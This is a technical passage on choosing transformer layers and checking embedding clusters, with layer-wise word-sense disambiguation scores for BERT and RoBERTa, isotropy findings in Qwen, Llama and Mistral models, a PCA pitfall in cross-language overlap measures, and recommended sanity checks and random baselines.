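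The test had two versions. In disambiguation, the candidates are only the senses of the given word, so "mouse" can be the animal or the device. In open matching, the candidates are all the senses in the inventory. The table shows F1 scores on the test data for the layer that did best on separate validation data.

| Model and test | Best layer | Score, best layer | Score, layer 12 | Score, weighted layers |
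|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, disambiguation | 11 | 72.9 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT, open matching | 7 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa, disambiguation | 10 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| RoBERTa, open matching | 4 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 59.2 |

The best layers are lower for open matching than for disambiguation, where the word is already known. In open matching, the vector must also identify the word, and lower layers encode word identity more strongly. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 64.8 on the disambiguation test.

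The last column combines all the layers. Loureiro and colleagues gave layer l, with validation score sₗ, the weight

wₗ = exp(sₗ/t) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/t)

A small t puts nearly all the weight on the best layers. They recommend t = 0.005 for disambiguation, where a layer that scores one percentage point below the best gets only 14% of the best layer's weight. For open matching they recommend t = 0.1, where the same layer gets 90%.

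Weighting can also protect against an unlucky choice of layer. In the base version of XLNet, layer 10 did best at disambiguation on the validation data (70.9) but scored only 55.4 on the test data, while the weighted combination scored 72.3.

RoBERTa's layer 10 gave poor clusters in Thompson and Mimno's experiment, but it is RoBERTa's best layer for word-sense disambiguation and slightly outperforms BERT's best layer. It must therefore contain usable information about word senses. The disambiguation method gets the centre of each sense from labelled examples, whereas k-means has to find centres without labels and tends to follow the directions with the most variance.

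The best layer therefore depends on the question. Grouping words by general meaning relies on differences between word types, which dominate in early layers, while separating a word's senses relies on differences between uses of the same word, which grow with depth.

### Middle layers in current models

In newer models, intermediate layers often work better than the last. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies on this. Skean and colleagues found in *Layer by Layer* (2025) that intermediate layers often outperformed the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks. Cheng and colleagues found in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025) that vectors in intermediate layers vary in more independent directions. They argue that these layers encode complex linguistic relationships.

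Coskun and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They took the vector of the last token in each prompt, from which the model predicts the answer letter. In the middle layers, IsoScore rose to a peak of about 0.012 and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next. At the same point, the vectors separated into clusters by answer.

| Model | Layers | Agreement of k-means clusters with correct answers (adjusted Rand index) |
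|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 0.16 to 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 to 17 | 0.25 to 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 to 19 | 0.31 to 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 to 15 | 0.08 to 0.39 |

Anisotropy, in the sense of uneven variance, increases as useful clusters appear. This is expected when there are few clusters, because four tight groups, for example, can differ along at most three directions.

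To test whether the drop in isotropy has a causal effect, Coskun and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance. Removing them in the layer after the drop reduced accuracy by up to 40%, while removing them in the three layers before it had little effect. They conclude that the drop matters for the model's decisions. A simpler explanation is that the directions with the most variance after the drop separate the answers, so removing them removes the information needed to tell the answers apart.

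This experiment is a reason not to remove top components by default when clustering. Removing them made sentence similarities more accurate in GPT-2, but it destroyed the clusters here.

These results do not show which layers are best for clustering ordinary words. The last token of a multiple-choice prompt is unusual because the model is about to give a one-letter answer.

In every layer of a model that predicts the next token, a token's vector cannot reflect the words after it. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tried to predict whether a noun in a short sentence was animate from the vectors of other words in that sentence. Vectors from a small Llama model worked poorly for words before the noun, while vectors from BERT worked at every position.

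### How PCA can discard the answer

The 21-model comparison by Holmström and colleagues shows how an analysis can go wrong even if the information is present in every layer. One of the methods they tested is supposed to measure how far a model uses the same representations for different languages. It works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages from one layer.
2. Use PCA to keep the fewest directions that cover 98% of the variance, but at least two.
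3. Describe each language's tokens by a Gaussian distribution, using their mean and covariance in the directions that remain.
4. Count the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high share is supposed to mean that the languages overlap.

Step 2 kept only two directions in the highest-scoring layer of SmolLM3, all the Qwen3 models and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters. These two directions contained almost no information about which language a text was in. A linear classifier trained on them identified the language about as well as guessing, while one trained on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time.

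The ten distributions in step 3 are then nearly identical, so a token fits its own language's distribution best only about one time in ten. This gives a score of about 0.9, even if the languages are perfectly separate in the discarded directions. The scores for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3 were 0.90 and 0.89, which look like almost complete overlap between languages but are what the method would produce if it had no information about language.

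Lowering the threshold from 98% to 90% did not help. A researcher could not have detected the problem from the mean cosine, because it is just as high in OPT-6.7B, which kept thousands of directions.

If first tokens with massive activations are the reason why two directions were enough, removing those tokens before PCA should solve the problem.

The same failure could affect clustering whenever a researcher keeps a fixed share of the variance. Keeping a fixed number of directions is safer (Thompson and Mimno kept 100), and standardising the coordinates first should also help. Researchers have to repeat the check for each version of a model, since 20 directions were kept for BLOOM-560M but only two for its instruction-tuned version.

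### Checks before clustering

The first step is to find out where the software reads the vectors. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2, for example, applies the final normalisation only to layer 12. You can test for this step by subtracting the normalisation's bias β from a vector and dividing each coordinate by the scale γ. If the vector has been normalised, the result has a length of about 27.7 for every token. The library you used is also worth recording, since Loureiro and colleagues got slightly better results for RoBERTa with a different library.

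The next step is to decide which tokens to include. First tokens, full stops and the markers that BERT adds to each input can have extreme values that dominate a whole layer's statistics. Vulić and colleagues found that leaving BERT's start and separator markers out of word vectors improved results across languages and layers. The markers and punctuation should stay in the text that the model reads, because it was trained with them, but their vectors should be left out of the clustering. With GPT-2, it helps to use long inputs and drop the first token of each. Comparing the statistics below with and without these tokens shows whether a few tokens are responsible for a layer's values.

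A researcher can measure the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of embeddings in every layer. About 5,000 pairs are enough, since the standard error is then at most about 0.014. The mean gives a baseline for judging individual similarities, but there is no cut-off above which clustering fails.

Some studies also report the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports a ratio of at least 0.85 and a mean cosine of at least 0.74 in every layer of three code models. The mean cosine is close to the square of this ratio unless the vectors differ greatly in length, so the ratio adds little information. In CodeLlama, for example, the lowest ratio is 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest mean cosine is 0.74.

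The mean cosine does not reveal uneven variance, so also calculate the share of the total variance in each coordinate:

shareᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

If all 768 coordinates had equal variance, each would account for 0.13% of the total. If one coordinate accounts for several per cent or more, a researcher can plot its values. If they form two separate groups, one of them made up of full stops or first tokens, the filter has missed those tokens. If the values vary widely among ordinary words, standardisation is the better remedy.

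A dominant direction can also be spread over many coordinates, so a researcher can also repeat the calculation for the principal components. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting both the mean cosine and the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance.

When each vector is an average over a whole text, it helps to check whether similarity depends on text length. Diera and colleagues compared code in 11 programming languages with English descriptions of the same problems. In one model, the average similarity between a language and the English descriptions had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value with the average length of programs in that language. They therefore restricted the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

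### Checks after clustering

A researcher can cluster the vectors before and after standardisation, with the same number of clusters, and compare the results using the adjusted Rand index. K-means also gives different results from different random starts, so the researcher needs to compare two runs on the same vectors as well. For example, two runs on the original vectors might have an index of 0.6. If the original and standardised clusters also have an index close to 0.6, standardisation has changed little. If their index is 0.1, the clusters depend heavily on how the coordinates are scaled. This comparison does not show which version is better, so the researcher has to judge that by reading the clusters or comparing them with labels.

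To check whether a cluster merely repeats the corpus, compare its word distribution with that of the corpus:

D(z) = Σᵢ Pr(wᵢ|z) log [Pr(wᵢ|z) / Pr(wᵢ)]

D(z) is 0 if cluster z has the same mix of words as the corpus. If the cluster contains only one word, and that word makes up 0.1% of the corpus, D(z) is log 1,000, or 6.9. The average of D(z) over clusters, weighted by cluster size, is the mutual information between words and clusters. As with entropy, it helps to check the individual values too, because the average can hide a mixture like RoBERTa's.

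Small clusters differ from the corpus by chance, so D(z) needs a random baseline. A researcher can get one by shuffling the cluster labels among all the tokens, which keeps the cluster sizes the same, and recalculating the scores. For example, if 1.2 million tokens are in 500 clusters, the average cluster has 2,400 tokens. If the corpus entropy is 9, a random cluster of that size has an average D(z) of at least 9 − log 2,400, or 1.2, so a real cluster with a D(z) of 1.2 would be no more distinctive than a random one.

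A second shuffle tests whether the clusters depend on context. It exchanges cluster labels only among occurrences of the same word type. Every cluster keeps the same word counts, so entropy, exclusivity, coherence and D(z) do not change. But agreement with labels for individual tokens, such as word senses or the subject of the document, can change. If that agreement stays the same after the shuffle, the clusters contain no more information about the labels than the words themselves do.

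Trained classifiers also need a random baseline, because they can succeed without any information from the language model. In one of Vulić and colleagues' tests, a neural network sorted pairs of English words into five classes, such as synonymy or no relation. The classes were equally common, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. With random vectors in place of BERT's, the network still reached an F1 score of 0.473. It may have learned which words tend to occur in which relation.

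Feng and colleagues used two other controls with their classifiers. In one, they replaced the true labels with random ones to measure how much a classifier can achieve by memorising. In the other, they gave the model each word without its sentence to measure how much of the result depends on context. The second control also works for clustering, since layer 0 of GPT-2 or RoBERTa gives a similar baseline without extra computation.
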